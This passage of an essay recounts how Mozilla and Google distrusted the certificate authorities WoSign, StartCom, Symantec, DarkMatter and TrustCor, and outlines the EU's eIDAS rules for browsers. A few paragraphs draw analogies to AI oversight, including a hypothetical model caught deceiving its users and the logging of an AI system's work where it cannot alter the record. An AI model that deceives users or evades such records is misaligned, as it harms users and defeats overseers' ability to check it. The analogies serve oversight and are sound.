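WoSign had suggested that it could be limited to the Chinese market. The investigators refused, because they thought users in China needed a trustworthy CA as much as users elsewhere.

StartCom's new chief executive, Iñigo Barreira, objected that StartCom had backdated only two certificates, that no user had suffered a security problem, and that other CAs had recently made mistakes without facing such severe consequences. Lamb answered that each secret SHA-1 signature had exposed the whole web to the risk of a forged CA certificate, and that StartCom had taken this risk for money. When another participant compared the case with a recent error by Comodo, Markham replied that Mozilla judged a CA's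 response to an incident as well as the incident itself, and that deliberate violations and lying were warning signs any CA could avoid. Wilson applied the same cut-off to both companies but gave StartCom a chance to return sooner.

Mozilla also permanently stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had audited WoSign without reporting that a large proportion of WoSign's certificates departed from its own published policy. Mozilla thought the office should also have noticed server software that was apparently almost five years out of date. WoSign said that some of its flaws had been too technical for auditors to find, and Mozilla accepted that a CA has to disclose problems to its auditor. That defence works for a hidden bug, but the departures from policy were visible in the certificates. Lamb pointed out that the auditor's reports were of no use whether it had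 missed the misconduct or kept quiet about it.

Another participant, Anand Kumria, wanted Mozilla to reject Ernst & Young audits worldwide. Markham replied that the global brand consists of separate local firms, and that Mozilla might widen the ban if others failed too. Even the narrow ban affected CNNIC, a Chinese CA that had no part in the deception but had used the same auditor. CNNIC was applying for full readmission after an earlier sanction, and Markham proposed to let its application go ahead on the expectation that a different firm would carry out its next audit.

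### A cut-off date that WoSign could falsify

Firefox would decide whether a certificate was new by its start date, which WoSign had already shown it was willing to falsify. Ryan Sleevi, one of the report's four signatories, asked Wilson how Mozilla could refuse to trust the two CAs with new certificates and still trust them not to backdate any.

Markham answered that Mozilla was relying on detection rather than the companies' word. Both had entered past certificates in CT logs and promised to log all future ones. If many unlogged certificates with older dates turned up on customers' websites, people would notice. WoSign itself had invited browsers to distrust any certificate it issued after 5 July 2016 without an SCT.

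This was a good defense against the kind of cheating WoSign was known for, which served paying customers with public websites. It was weaker against a single backdated certificate used in a targeted attack, like the one on Google users in Iran, because such a certificate might never appear in a log.

Mozilla's threat of immediate removal was least credible in the first months and became more credible as certificates expired. Mozilla had chosen staged distrust to avoid breaking the many sites that depended on the two CAs, and carrying out the threat would have broken them all at once. Kurt Roeckx, a participant in the discussion, counted 196,100 valid certificates at the start of October 2016 and calculated that 138,156 would still be valid a year later.

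Sleevi also worried about people who did not use Firefox. Some software, including widely used versions of Windows and Android, could only trust a root completely or not at all. As long as Firefox accepted the old certificates, the makers of such software would be under pressure to accept everything the two CAs issued, including new certificates. Sleevi asked whether Mozilla would consider full distrust in about six months if other browser makers joined it. Wilson thought one year might be too short for customers and two years seemed long. The final decision allowed removal at any time after March 2017.

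Google accepted more disruption in return for better protection. On 31 October Whalley announced that Chrome 56 would refuse certificates issued after 21 October, and would accept older ones only if they met Chrome's CT rules or belonged to a limited set of known customer domains. Some existing customers' certificates would stop working. Google planned to reduce these exceptions in later versions until it fully distrusted both CAs. It also made the same threat of immediate removal. Apple had acted before either of them, with a cut-off of 19 September according to a participant in Mozilla's discussion. In later cases, such as Entrust's in 2024, Google avoided the problem by basing the cut-off on SCTs.

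### Readmission: punishment or time to change

Mozilla allowed both CAs to apply again, but only with new roots. Ayer had argued for this because WoSign and StartCom might have issued other bad certificates that nobody had found. Restoring the old roots would make any such certificates valid again, whereas new roots would have operated only under the new controls.

WoSign could apply for readmission from 1 June 2017. StartCom could apply earlier if it proved that WoSign no longer had any control over StartCom's staff or software. Wilson set six further conditions in *WoSign*, an entry in Mozilla's bug tracker. WoSign had to list the changes it would make to prevent new violations, then make them and update its written policy to forbid backdating certificates by more than one day. Outside auditors approved by Mozilla had to confirm the changes, check that WoSign complied with the Baseline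 Requirements, and complete a full security audit of its issuing systems, which the investigators had first proposed as a code audit. Finally, every certificate had to contain SCTs from at least one Google log and one non-Google log.

The logging condition led to a dispute because the companies had trouble finding another log that could handle their volume. Ryan Hurst saw no harm in the companies using their own log alongside Google's. Tom Ritter objected that a company that had backdated certificates would manipulate its log as soon as it stood to gain. Wilson settled on a compromise. WoSign should avoid using its own log, and for as long as it did use it, it would have to keep showing that it was looking for another.

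The investigators originally proposed a minimum wait of one year. Stefan Paletta asked Markham why an extensive audit would be enough to readmit WoSign after a year but not immediately. Paletta suggested that the wait might be a punishment, and that punishment might be needed to deter other CAs. Markham said that Mozilla had considered precedent and proportion, but also that WoSign needed to make significant technical changes and might be tempted to rush them if the wait were shorter. Erwann Abalea added that auditors can only examine what a CA has already done, so another audit right away would reach the same bad result.

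Abalea's argument is the most convincing, because it links the wait to the time WoSign needed to produce something new for an auditor to examine. The final terms are consistent with it, since Wilson cut the wait to a little over seven months and let StartCom apply sooner if it could prove its independence, which would be odd if the purpose were a fixed penalty. But the conditions dealt mostly with WoSign's systems and did not require a change of management, although the main offence had been its managers' dishonesty. The logging condition at least made new dishonesty easier to detect.

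### What became of the two companies

In October 2016 WoSign told customers that it would sell certificates from another, trusted CA. The Polish CA Certum had issued certificates vouching for one of WoSign's roots. It revoked them in November and reported that WoSign had lost its WebTrust seal, the mark of an accepted audit.

Wu (2017), in *WoSign new system passed Cure 53 system security audit*, announced in July that WoSign's new system had passed an audit by Cure53, a security firm that Mozilla had approved. Readers asked what had happened to Wang, whom WoSign had promised the previous October to remove as chief executive. Wang replied that the post was vacant and that he was now chief operating officer, in charge of daily operations. Itzhak Daniel, one of the readers, took this as a strong indication that nothing had really changed.

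Sleevi, who had seen the full audit, objected more fundamentally that the system as designed could not comply with the Baseline Requirements, and that if WoSign changed it enough to comply, Cure53's audit would no longer cover the system in use. Sleevi advised WoSign to meet Mozilla's conditions in the order Mozilla had set, starting with WoSign's own analysis of what had gone wrong. In the same discussion, Jonathan Rudenberg listed ten certificates that StartCom had issued in the previous few months that broke the rules. They came from a new intermediate CA, so StartCom could not blame its old one.

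WoSign, by then also known as WoTrus, later sent Mozilla a list of changes, which included new software, automatic checks before each certificate was issued, and a five-person compliance department with authority to stop anyone, including Wang, from breaking the rules. The company still had to create new roots, undergo further audits and apply for readmission. Markham had already closed Mozilla's entry on WoSign's readmission as "incomplete" until the company applied again, and the entry still has that status.

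## Symantec, 2015–2018: removing a widely used authority in stages

The American security company Symantec was a far larger CA than WoSign or StartCom, with millions of valid certificates under brands such as VeriSign, Thawte, GeoTrust and RapidSSL. Google first penalised it in 2015 by requiring it to record all new certificates in public logs. After a second investigation in 2017, Google and Mozilla decided to distrust almost every certificate from Symantec's existing systems, but spread the change over more than a year. They faulted Symantec for letting other companies issue certificates with little supervision and for being slow to disclose problems it knew about, but did not accuse it of a planned deception like WoSign's.

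### Test certificates and compulsory logging

On 14 September 2015, Symantec's Thawte brand issued a precertificate for google.com that Google had not requested. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reported that Google found it in the CT logs, which Chrome already required for extended-validation certificates. The precertificate came from an internal Symantec test and was valid for one day. Google had no reason to think users had been at risk.

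Symantec then disclosed 23 test certificates in the names of five organisations, including Google and the browser maker Opera. Ryan Sleevi, a Google engineer, wrote in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2015) that Google found several more after a few minutes of searching the logs. Symantec searched again and announced another 164 certificates for 76 web domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. According to Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, a public list of charges with Symantec's replies, the practice dated back to 2009. Symantec dismissed three employees over it.

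Google was most concerned that Symantec could not establish the extent of the problem even after an alert and an audit. It therefore required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016, and warned that Chrome might show errors for any that did not comply. It also asked Symantec to explain why it had missed the additional certificates, and to have outsiders check whether its internal audit logs were safe from tampering. Symantec's customers lost nothing, and outsiders could now see all of its new certificates.

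### The investigation of 2017

On 19 January 2017 Andrew Ayer, who had also examined the WoSign evidence, posted a list of about 270 suspicious certificates he had found in CT logs. They came from several CAs and contained words such as "test" or "example". In April, Symantec's policy manager said in *Symantec Response T* (Medin, 2017) that 127 of the certificates were Symantec's and that a Korean company, CrossCert, had issued all 127. The day after Ayer's post, Symantec revoked the 31 that were still valid.

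Four outside companies, CrossCert, Certisign, Certsuperior and Certisur, could check applicants and issue website certificates in Symantec's name. Symantec's software flagged risky requests, including those with "test" in them, and held them until a trained employee cleared the flag. Most flags were false alarms, so clearing them was routine. CrossCert's managers had authorised staff to clear the flags on test certificates without the required checks, and Symantec had no process for reviewing cleared flags.

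Symantec told Mozilla that it relied on independent audits to supervise the four companies. CrossCert had issued all 127 certificates either before June 2012 or after June 2016, so its latest audit, which covered the year to June 2016, could not have caught them. But Symantec could have noticed other problems with the audits. CrossCert had cut the scope of its own audit to save money. Certisur had apparently never had an audit against the Baseline Requirements. Certsuperior's auditor found badly trained staff issuing certificates from an insecure network. Symantec made Certsuperior fix these problems, but did not check the certificates Certsuperior had already issued until the partner programme closed in 2017. Mozilla concluded that only luck had kept the other three companies from repeating what happened at CrossCert.

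Symantec had also given a few large customers their own intermediate CAs. One of these customers, UniCredit, repeatedly broke the rules in 2016 and had no proper audit. Symantec told UniCredit to stop issuing certificates but left its intermediate CA working, and revoked it only after UniCredit issued another certificate.

### 127 certificates or 30,000

On 23 March 2017 Google announced that the number of misissued certificates had grown from 127 to at least 30,000 as it asked Symantec more questions. Symantec replied that the correct number was 127 and that none of these certificates had harmed anyone. In a statement that CircleID (2017) reprinted, Symantec called Google's claims "exaggerated and misleading" and complained that Google had singled it out, although Ayer's list included certificates from other CAs.

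Symantec had promised to recheck more than 10,000 certificates from CrossCert and to review more than 20,000 from the other three companies. Google's figure of 30,000 appears to be the sum of these. Nobody had shown that each certificate was faulty, so Symantec was right that the figure was not a count of proven errors. But Google had good reason to worry about all of them, because neither it nor Symantec could be confident that the four companies had made the required checks.

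Symantec rechecked CrossCert's certificates from scratch because CrossCert's records were incomplete. For the other three companies, it only reviewed their own records, which Mozilla thought might also be unreliable. Symantec refused to revoke all the certificates at once, arguing that this would disrupt customers without a clear security reason. Sleevi responded with questions about which Baseline Requirements allowed Symantec to make that choice.

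Mozilla tried to separate the serious charges from the weak ones. In *Symantec Conclusions and Next Steps*, Markham (2017) rated six charges major and dropped three for lack of evidence. One of the three concerned intermediate CAs with inadequate audits, and Mozilla reinstated it after Sleevi pointed out gaps in the audit documents. Mozilla also acknowledged that it had not objected when Symantec submitted critical audit reports for 2015, and that it would therefore be unreasonable to punish Symantec just because those reports existed.

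### How much of the web used Symantec

Google said in its March proposal that Symantec had issued more than 30% of valid certificates in January 2015, and that its share had fallen since. In Firefox's usage data, Symantec accounted for 42% of certificate checks. Google cautioned that this figure overstated how many sites a removal would affect, because it counted busy sites many times. Symantec claimed to secure more than 80% of the world's e-commerce transactions. A December scan by the security company Rapid7 (2017) still found about 7 million valid certificates under the Symantec, GeoTrust and RapidSSL names.

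Google was certain that removing Symantec immediately would do damage. Site owners would have to choose a new CA in a hurry, and until they did, their visitors would see so many warnings that they might learn to ignore them. Some sites also served old devices that recognised only the oldest roots, several of which Symantec had bought.

### From the March proposal to the July plan

*Final Decision by Google on Symantec* (Markham, 2017) reproduces both Google's first proposal and its final plan. Google had also published a version in May, which Markham forwarded to Mozilla's forum.

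| | March 2017 | May 2017 | July 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New certificates | Symantec issues them, for nine months at most | An independent CA issues them from 8 August 2017 | An independent CA issues them from 1 December 2017 |
| Existing certificates | Chrome refuses the longest-lived first, and by early 2018 all with a life of more than nine months | Chrome refuses those from before June 2015 in August 2017 and those from before June 2016 in January 2018 | Chrome refuses those from before June 2016 in April 2018 and the rest in October 2018 |

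Under the March proposal, a site with a two-year certificate would have needed a replacement by Chrome 61, due in September 2017. Symantec could have issued the replacement, but the site would have needed another within nine months. Google also wanted to stop displaying the company names in Symantec's extended-validation certificates for at least a year.

Symantec answered on 26 April. It said its customers included banks, hospitals and government agencies that rarely let employees comment in public. Some had devices or mobile apps that accepted only Symantec certificates, and would have to rewrite the software to change CA. Some thought merely planning a move could take years. Symantec offered more frequent audits, an outside review of its extended-validation certificates and of its partners' work, and a new check on long-lived certificates after nine months. Richard Wang of WoSign supported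 the offer and said WoSign was still replacing its own customers' certificates after six months.

One participant in Mozilla's discussion objected that Symantec was in effect claiming to be too big to fail, and that more audits could not repair the damage because Symantec had ignored the ones it already had. The participant suggested phasing out all the old roots while Symantec moved customers to new ones, and letting devices that never used a browser keep using the old roots. The eventual plan was close to this.

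Google met Symantec on 12 May and published a revised plan a week later, citing comments about the disruption its first plan would cause. The new plan was more lenient towards Symantec's customers, who would keep their extended-validation display and could again buy certificates with the normal maximum life. But it was stricter towards Symantec, which would have to stop issuing certificates itself until it had built a new system and the main root programs had accepted it. In the meantime, an unaffiliated CA that had been trusted for at least two years would check applicants and issue the certificates. Any misissuance would count against both companies.

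Most of the later changes concerned dates. According to *Symantec Update on SubCA Proposal* (Medin, 2017), Symantec had been looking for a partner since June. Symantec asked for a single cut-off date, instead of two, for certificates issued before June 2016, and Google agreed. By July, Google and Mozilla had also settled on late 2018 as the date to stop trusting all certificates issued from the old systems.

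They disagreed about when to refuse the certificates issued before June 2016. Markham proposed 1 December 2017. Google chose April 2018 because October was too soon and many companies freeze changes to their systems around the end of the year. Alex Gaynor, a participant in Mozilla's discussion, replied that these companies could replace their certificates before the freeze, and that Mozilla should not reward a CA for dragging out the process. Jonathan Rudenberg noted that Symantec had apparently not warned its customers about the earlier dates, which suggested that it did not expect the dates to cause them much trouble.

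Vincent Lynch, who worked for a company that sold Symantec certificates, thought that two sets of dates would confuse site owners. J.C. Jones argued that Firefox would gain little by acting first, because Chrome's users, who were far more numerous, would still be exposed. Mozilla adopted a date close to Google's, which gave site owners a clear deadline but meant that Google had effectively set the schedule for both browsers.

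### Why June 2016 was the dividing line

Google first refused the certificates issued before 1 June 2016, because Symantec had not had to log most of them. If one of Symantec's partners had misissued a certificate in 2015, outsiders might never have seen it. They were much more likely to detect a bad certificate issued after the logging rule began, so Google could accept the later ones for another six months.

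The date also avoided the main weakness of WoSign's cut-off, which was that a CA could evade it by backdating certificates. Symantec would have gained nothing by backdating a certificate to before June 2016, because Chrome was about to refuse certificates that old. Certificates with later dates had to meet Chrome's logging rules.

The 2015 logging rule made a more gradual removal possible in 2018. A developer who suspects an AI system but is not ready to withdraw it could similarly start by recording the system's work where the system cannot alter the record. If later evidence justified withdrawal, users could discard or recheck the unrecorded work first.

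### The sale to DigiCert and the final timetable

Symantec never built its new system. In August 2017 it announced that it would sell its certificate business, including the staff, roots and technology, to DigiCert, a competing CA. DigiCert would also act as the independent CA that Google's plan required. *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (Google, 2017) kept the agreed dates, and so did Mozilla. The change of owner was not evidence that Symantec's partners had properly checked the people who held the old certificates.

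DigiCert took over issuing Symantec's certificates on 1 December 2017. It could reuse Symantec's earlier checks on a customer, but a certificate based on them could last only 13 months. Chrome 65 refused certificates that the old systems issued after the handover. The April stage took effect in Chrome 66 and the October stage in Chrome 70.

The plan made some allowance for the dependencies Symantec had described. Google (2018) let companies switch off the distrust on their own computers until 1 January 2019. Under a special agreement with DigiCert, customers could still get certificates from the old systems for devices that did not use a browser. Makers of other software could also wait. Red Hat, which makes a version of the Linux operating system, told customers to expect a broader distrust later.

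### Sites that missed the deadlines

In February 2018, *Quantifying Untrusted Symantec Certificates* tested the web's million most popular sites against the rules in Chrome's code. About a million addresses supported encryption, counting versions with and without "www" separately. Of these, 11,510 were due to fail in April, including icloud.com and tesla.com, and another 91,627 in October.

Most of the first group acted in time. Mozilla's *Distrust of Symantec TLS Certificates* (2018) reported in March that about 1% of the top million sites would fail in Firefox 60. The figure had fallen below 0.15% just before the browser's release on 9 May, according to a later Mozilla update.

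The second stage went less smoothly. In July, 3.5% of the top million sites still had certificates that Firefox 63 was due to refuse in October. The share had fallen but was still well over 1% when Mozilla postponed the change to Firefox 64. Mozilla acknowledged in *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust* that the delay left users at additional risk. Many site owners seemed not to know about the deadline, although DigiCert had contacted customers and was offering free replacements. Others seemed to be waiting until the last moment.

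Google kept its October date but showed the error pages to only a small percentage of Chrome 70's users at first, then extended them to everyone over several weeks. Shortly before the release, the security researcher Scott Helme found 1,139 popular sites still unprepared, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Chrome 70's Upcoming Security Change Will Break Hundreds of Sites*. That is about 0.1% of the top million sites, far below Mozilla's figure, but the two counts came from different dates and probably different methods.

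Test versions of the browsers probably helped more than the length of the notice did. Both browser makers introduced each stage in these versions weeks or months before the main release, so a small group of users saw the errors first. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* credits the Chrome 70 test version with prompting many sites to replace their certificates, even though site owners had already had more than a year's notice.

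### Google as judge and competitor

When Google published its March proposal, people on the Let's Encrypt forum asked whether it was related to Google starting its own CA. The reply in sahsanu, *[OffTopic] Intent to Deprecate and Remove* was that Symantec's failure to follow the Baseline Requirements was a more likely reason. Both could be true, since a competitor can have a commercial motive for making an accurate accusation.

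The case against Symantec did not depend on trusting Google. Ayer found the first certificates in public logs, Symantec confirmed many of the facts, and Mozilla published its own findings with Symantec's replies. Mozilla also wanted to refuse the older certificates sooner than Google did. Google's first proposal would have let Symantec continue issuing certificates, and the final plan let customers move to any trusted CA. Executives from three other security companies told eWEEK that Google was right to act or that its proposal was not too harsh.

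Another objection was that Symantec had more faults because it issued more certificates. *Thoughts on Google versus Symantec* says it is hard to tell whether Symantec was worse than other CAs or just bigger, but notes that Comodo had a better reputation. Size could explain a larger number of mistakes, but not why Symantec relied on audits to supervise its partners and then overlooked the faults in them.

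Google's conflict of interest was harder to dismiss when it came to exceptions. Google and Apple were among the customers to which Symantec had given intermediate CAs, and Chrome and Firefox continued to accept certificates from the two companies' intermediates after distrusting the roots above them. Google justified the exemption on the grounds that these CAs were independently run and audited. By then, Symantec's other customers of this kind had lost their intermediates. The exemption was therefore defensible, but Google was deciding whether its own certificates would keep working. An AI company deciding whether to withdraw a competitor's model from its own platform would face similar suspicion, especially if it exempted one of its own products.

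Mozilla's second opinion was not fully independent of Google's, because Sleevi had written Google's March proposal and was also one of Symantec's most persistent critics in Mozilla's discussion. Symantec also had no one to appeal to. Google had invited public comment through the process it uses for changes to Chrome's web features, which normally ends with approval from designated reviewers. It skipped that approval for the final plan, saying the process did not yet suit decisions about CAs, and treated the plan as a decision about its own product.

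## DarkMatter and TrustCor: exclusion without proven misissuance, and who may appeal

Browser makers removed DigiNotar, WoSign and Symantec for their own conduct as CAs. In 2019 and 2022 they acted against two smaller CAs, DarkMatter and TrustCor, largely because of what their owners or related companies had allegedly done. Nobody showed that either had issued a certificate for use in an attack. DarkMatter appealed within Mozilla and lost. The European Union (EU) has since passed a law that gives public authorities a say when a browser maker blocks certain state-approved certificates.

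### The reports about DarkMatter

DarkMatter was a cybersecurity company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In December 2017 it asked Mozilla to add four root certificates, two of its own and two for the UAE's national certificate system. Browsers already accepted its certificates because the CA QuoVadis had signed six intermediate CA certificates for it. Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla pointed out that QuoVadis's owner, DigiCert, had no technical control over these intermediates, so DarkMatter could already issue certificates as freely as a root CA.

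The Intercept, citing people familiar with DarkMatter's activities, reported in 2016 that the company was looking for software flaws that would let it take over phones and surveillance cameras. In 2019 Reuters reported that a UAE hacking operation, Project Raven, had moved to DarkMatter in 2016. According to former staff and internal documents, the operation had spied on Americans and used a tool called Karma to break into iPhones. One target was the wife of a man serving ten years in prison for damaging the country's unity.

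In *DarkMatter Concerns* (2019), Wayne Thayer, who was in charge of Mozilla's CA policy, asked Mozilla's public forum whether Mozilla should distrust the six intermediates and refuse the new roots. He wrote that Mozilla knew of no direct evidence of misused certificates, but that the reports strongly suggested misuse was likely. Scott Rea, who ran DarkMatter's certificate business, replied that the company's work was solely defensive and that it had never carried out offensive operations against any nationality.

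DarkMatter had broken some technical rules. CAs must put at least 64 random bits in each certificate's serial number, but Corey Bonnell, a participant in the discussion, found that the first bit was zero in all 23 certificates listed in DarkMatter's application. If that bit were random, the chance of this would be about one in 8.4 million. Rea correctly answered that serial numbers have to be positive, which requires a zero in that position, but this left only 63 random bits. Thayer considered this a violation, but not one serious enough to prompt an inquiry into distrust, and left it out of the decision.

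### Mozilla's reasons for refusing DarkMatter

Wilson's view of the case depended heavily on an earlier one. When the Chinese CA CNNIC applied to Mozilla in 2009, people warned of credible reports that it had taken part in intercepting web traffic. Wilson approved the application because nobody had technical evidence of misissuance. In 2015 Mozilla withdrew its trust after someone used an intermediate CA under CNNIC's root to make certificates for interception. Wilson concluded that "rigid application of the policy left our users at risk".

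She also mentioned TeliaSonera, another CA whose application had drawn political objections. Its roots were still in Mozilla's store, and she knew of no evidence that it had deliberately issued a fraudulent certificate. Suspicion had therefore proved justified in her other example but, as far as anyone knew, not in TeliaSonera's case.

On 9 July 2019, after more than four months of discussion, Thayer recommended distrusting the intermediates and refusing the roots, and Wilson agreed. Thayer relied on four independent and extensively sourced articles that reputable news organisations had published over several years. He said they gave "some indication" that the allegations were credible. He described the choice as between "where there's smoke there's fire" and "innocent until proven guilty", and acknowledged solid arguments on both sides. He thought it reasonable to conclude that DarkMatter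 posed a significant risk to users. This standard was far below proof that the company had spied on anyone or misused a certificate.

DarkMatter was moving its CA business to a separate company, DigitalTrust, but Faisal Al Bannai controlled both. Thayer did not believe that new names and legal structures would make them independent.

DigitalTrust protested the next day that Mozilla had let a single false media allegation outweigh 508 audit controls. It demanded that Mozilla publish its new standard and apply it to every CA that worked closely with a government. It also objected that the UAE would now have to depend on a foreign or commercial CA to protect its citizens.

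Mozilla did offer DigitalTrust a more limited role as a "managed" subordinate of a CA that Mozilla already trusted. That CA would keep the private keys and check who controlled each web address, so DigitalTrust could serve local customers but could not issue a certificate on its own.

Two weeks after Mozilla's decision, O'Brien (2019) announced in *DarkMatter CAs in Google Chrome and Android* that Google would take similar steps. Within two days, Rea complained that Chrome was already rejecting the certificates and that customers had no time to replace them.

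### TrustCor and the spyware company

TrustCor was a Panamanian company with a postal address in Canada and three roots in Mozilla's store. In November 2022, two academics, Joel Reardon and Serge Egelman, described its links to Measurement Systems, a company that had distributed a spyware component for Android apps. The two companies had the same corporate officers, and the same firm had registered their web domains. The spyware's code was heavily disguised in every app where the researchers had found it except a test version of MsgSafe, TrustCor's encrypted email service. The researchers found no misissued certificates.

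IT Brew's *Mozilla, Microsoft ditch root certificate authority under cloud of suspicion* (2022) repeated further details from The Washington Post. TrustCor's mailing address was a mail drop at a UPS Store in Toronto. Its website named two leaders, but one had died months earlier and the other had apparently left in 2019.

On 8 November Mozilla (2022) sent TrustCor a list of questions about its ownership, with a deadline of 22 November, and said in advance what it would do depending on the answers. If TrustCor could show that the accusations had no merit, it would keep its place. If the concerns were justified but TrustCor had not misused certificates, Mozilla would refuse new certificates and let existing ones expire. Any misuse or backdating would lead to faster removal. Google asked about what it called "coincidences", including that TrustCor's auditor had no other public CA as a client,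 and that the audit statements placed TrustCor's operations in Toronto although its data centres were in Phoenix.

Rachel McPherson, TrustCor's vice president of CA operations, replied at length. She said that the two companies had shared a group of investment funds until 2021, that staff had learned of this only recently, and that a contract kept shareholders away from the CA. She attributed the spyware component to a developer who had put it in a test app that hardly anyone used and who had never had access to the CA's systems. She accused the researchers of relying on a "transitive property" by which any two companies with a common investor became affiliates, which would put most businesses, and even other CAs, under suspicion. Another participant, who had worked with TrustCor in the CA/Browser Forum, vouched for its security practices and its handling of four earlier incidents.

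In its decision of 30 November, Mozilla listed the facts it believed TrustCor had not disputed. The companies had shared officers until at least 2021, and TrustCor's finance chief had also been an officer of the firms that owned them both. The developer had been able to read the spyware's source code and change MsgSafe's. McPherson ran both the CA and MsgSafe day to day, which weakened her claim that they were separate. Wilson set aside other alleged links that nobody had substantiated or refuted, and said there was no evidence of misissuance.

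Wilson called it unacceptable for a CA to have such close ties, through ownership and operation, to a distributor of malware. She then weighed the risk against TrustCor's value to users. TrustCor had argued for that value largely by citing MsgSafe, but the service's servers could read messages that it advertised as end-to-end encrypted.

The browser makers all decided to distrust TrustCor, but on different schedules. Mozilla refused certificates with start dates after 30 November and let older ones expire. It threatened faster removal if TrustCor backdated certificates, as it had with WoSign. Microsoft set its cutoff at 1 November, as gHacks' *Mozilla and Microsoft distrust TrustCor root certificates in their browsers* also reported. McPherson said that Microsoft had given no warning and that the earlier date hurt more than 1,200 customers who had obtained certificates in good faith during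 November. In December Google announced that Chrome 111, due in March 2023, would refuse all TrustCor certificates.

Google also put the burden of proof on TrustCor, writing that the discussion "did not demonstrate why continued trust is justified". Mozilla, by contrast, had said that the concerns about TrustCor were substantiated. That standard is harder for a root program to meet, and it gives the CA specific findings to contest.

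### Guilt by association

Both companies complained that Mozilla had judged them by the conduct of others. A common reply was that nobody has a right to be trusted. Nick Lamb, who had also taken part in the WoSign debate, wrote that due process did not apply between private parties and that exclusion from a root program was not a penalty. In Mozilla's final decision on DarkMatter, Wilson endorsed another participant's comparison of trusting a certificate authority to guaranteeing a large loan. A guarantor should be very sure of the borrower, because the guarantor must pay if the borrower doesn't.

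The comparison is a good argument for caution about new CAs, because few people depend on a newcomer and the web has plenty of other CAs. It is less convincing for a CA that browsers already accept, because its customers' websites stop working when browsers withdraw trust. It also does not explain why association should count as evidence.

A CA's ties to a suspect owner or company matter if that owner or company could direct the CA and had a reason to misuse it. A clean record then offers little reassurance, because spying on one person might take only one certificate that never appears in a public log. Al Bannai controlled both DarkMatter and DigitalTrust, and a company that spied on people's communications could have used a CA directly. But DarkMatter denied the spying. In TrustCor's case the main facts were not in dispute, although distributing spyware through apps is less closely related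 to intercepting web traffic.

Mozilla thus had firmer evidence against TrustCor than against DarkMatter. It had also asked specific questions and considered the answers before deciding. Its decision on DarkMatter is easier to defend as a refusal of new roots than as a withdrawal of existing trust. The offer of a managed role reduced the harm a mistake could do, since DigitalTrust could still have served its customers under another CA's control.

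An AI developer could face a similar problem after catching one model deceiving its users. Other models built from the same training might have clean records but share the cause of the deception. The developer could keep such a model in use but require a separate system or a person to approve its important actions, much as the managed role would have removed DigitalTrust's control of the signing keys.

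The charge of inconsistency was a stronger objection than the charge of guilt by association. The blog Unmitigated Risk describes a "DarkMatter paradox", in which a CA with no record of abuse was excluded while government-affiliated CAs with documented failures remained trusted. Its most recent example is Brazil's ICP-Brasil, which announced in August 2024 that it would stop issuing website certificates and then issued one for google.com in November. The blog connects that case with Microsoft's root program, so the case does not show that Mozilla applied a double standard. McPherson made a broader complaint, noting that some other members of the root programs were governments or belonged to defence companies.

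Mozilla's statements about its own test were not entirely consistent. Thayer refused to consider the benefits of DarkMatter's CA because Mozilla had changed its policy the year before to consider only risks. But Wilson said the question about DarkMatter was whether the risks outweighed the benefits, and in 2022 she applied that test to TrustCor.

One participant in the DarkMatter discussion had tried to define the disqualifying conduct more precisely. The participant suggested lying, which is incompatible with a business based on trust, and attacking people through flaws in their software, since a company with tools to break into iPhones probably had some for Firefox too. These rules could apply to any CA, whatever its nationality, but Mozilla would still have had to decide whether the press reports were true.

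### DarkMatter's appeal within Mozilla

Mozilla divides its work into modules, each with an owner who makes the decisions. For CAs, the owner hears public comments first but does not need a consensus. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can appeal to a committee of Firefox's engineering leaders. DarkMatter and DigitalTrust addressed their appeal to Mozilla's board of directors, but it went to this committee. *Top Level Module Committee Response to Dark Matter Root Inclusion Request Appeal* (Rescorla, 2020) announced on 24 February 2020 that the committee had rejected the appeal, more than seven months after the original decision.

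The committee would overrule a module owner only if it considered this necessary, for instance because the decision was clearly wrong or the process was substantially flawed. It therefore asked whether Thayer could reasonably have found the reports credible, and whether he could reasonably have concluded that the alleged conduct put users at risk. It answered yes to both questions without deciding whether DarkMatter had spied on anyone.

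| DarkMatter's complaint | The committee's answer |
|---|---|
| Mozilla had a conflict of interest, because most of its revenue came from search companies that also had an interest in the CA business | The connection was "tenuous at best", since there were already many CAs, including a free one |
| Thayer had framed the discussion unfairly from the start | Thayer had properly explained why he was considering distrust, and the discussion was there to inform him, not to make him an impartial arbiter |
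| Thayer had ignored relevant facts and exaggerated the risk | The decision was within his discretion |
| Mozilla had discriminated against the UAE and ignored successful audits | Audits are a minimum requirement, and the policy serves users, who could still get certificates, not states |
| Thayer had wrongly treated separate companies as one | The question was a practical one, and misconduct by one company could reflect on its sibling |
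| Mozilla had broken competition law | The committee was not the right body to consider this |

The committee's answer about fairness shows the procedure's main limit, which is that an appeal can correct an unreasonable decision but may well leave in place one that is reasonable but mistaken. Thayer proposed distrust, led the discussion and made the recommendation. The appeal then went to other people at Mozilla, who deferred to his view of the facts and to Mozilla's wide discretion over removals.

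The appeal also did not stop Google from blocking DarkMatter's intermediates while it was pending. Lamb thought the block made strategic sense as a response to a CA that had appealed to someone above the decision-makers. Matthew Hardeman, another participant, objected that this would penalise a company merely for seeking due process. Hardeman was right about the incentive. A root program may need to block a CA during an appeal to protect users, but if it holds the appeal itself against the CA, others will be afraid to appeal.

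### The EU's rules for browser makers

By contrast, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* (2024), which revised the eIDAS law on electronic identification and related services, gives public authorities a role in reviewing what browser makers do. Each member state has a supervisory body that can grant a CA "qualified" status, which allows it to issue qualified website certificates. These also confirm the identity of the person or company behind a site. The regulation obliges browser makers to recognise these certificates and display the identity information in a user-friendly way, although small companies are partly exempt during their first five years as browser makers. It also rules out any mandatory requirements for the certificates beyond those in the law itself.

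Article 45a of the amended law forbids browser makers to take measures that conflict with these duties. The European Union allows one exception, with the following procedure:

1. The browser maker must have substantiated concerns about a security breach or a loss of integrity that affects an identified certificate or set of certificates.
2. It may then take precautionary measures against those certificates. It does not need permission first.
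3. Without undue delay, it must send a written account of its concerns and measures to the European Commission, the supervisory body, the certificate's holder and the CA that issued it.
4. The supervisory body acknowledges the notice and investigates.
5. If the investigation does not lead to the withdrawal of the certificate's qualified status, the supervisory body informs the browser maker and asks it to end the measures.

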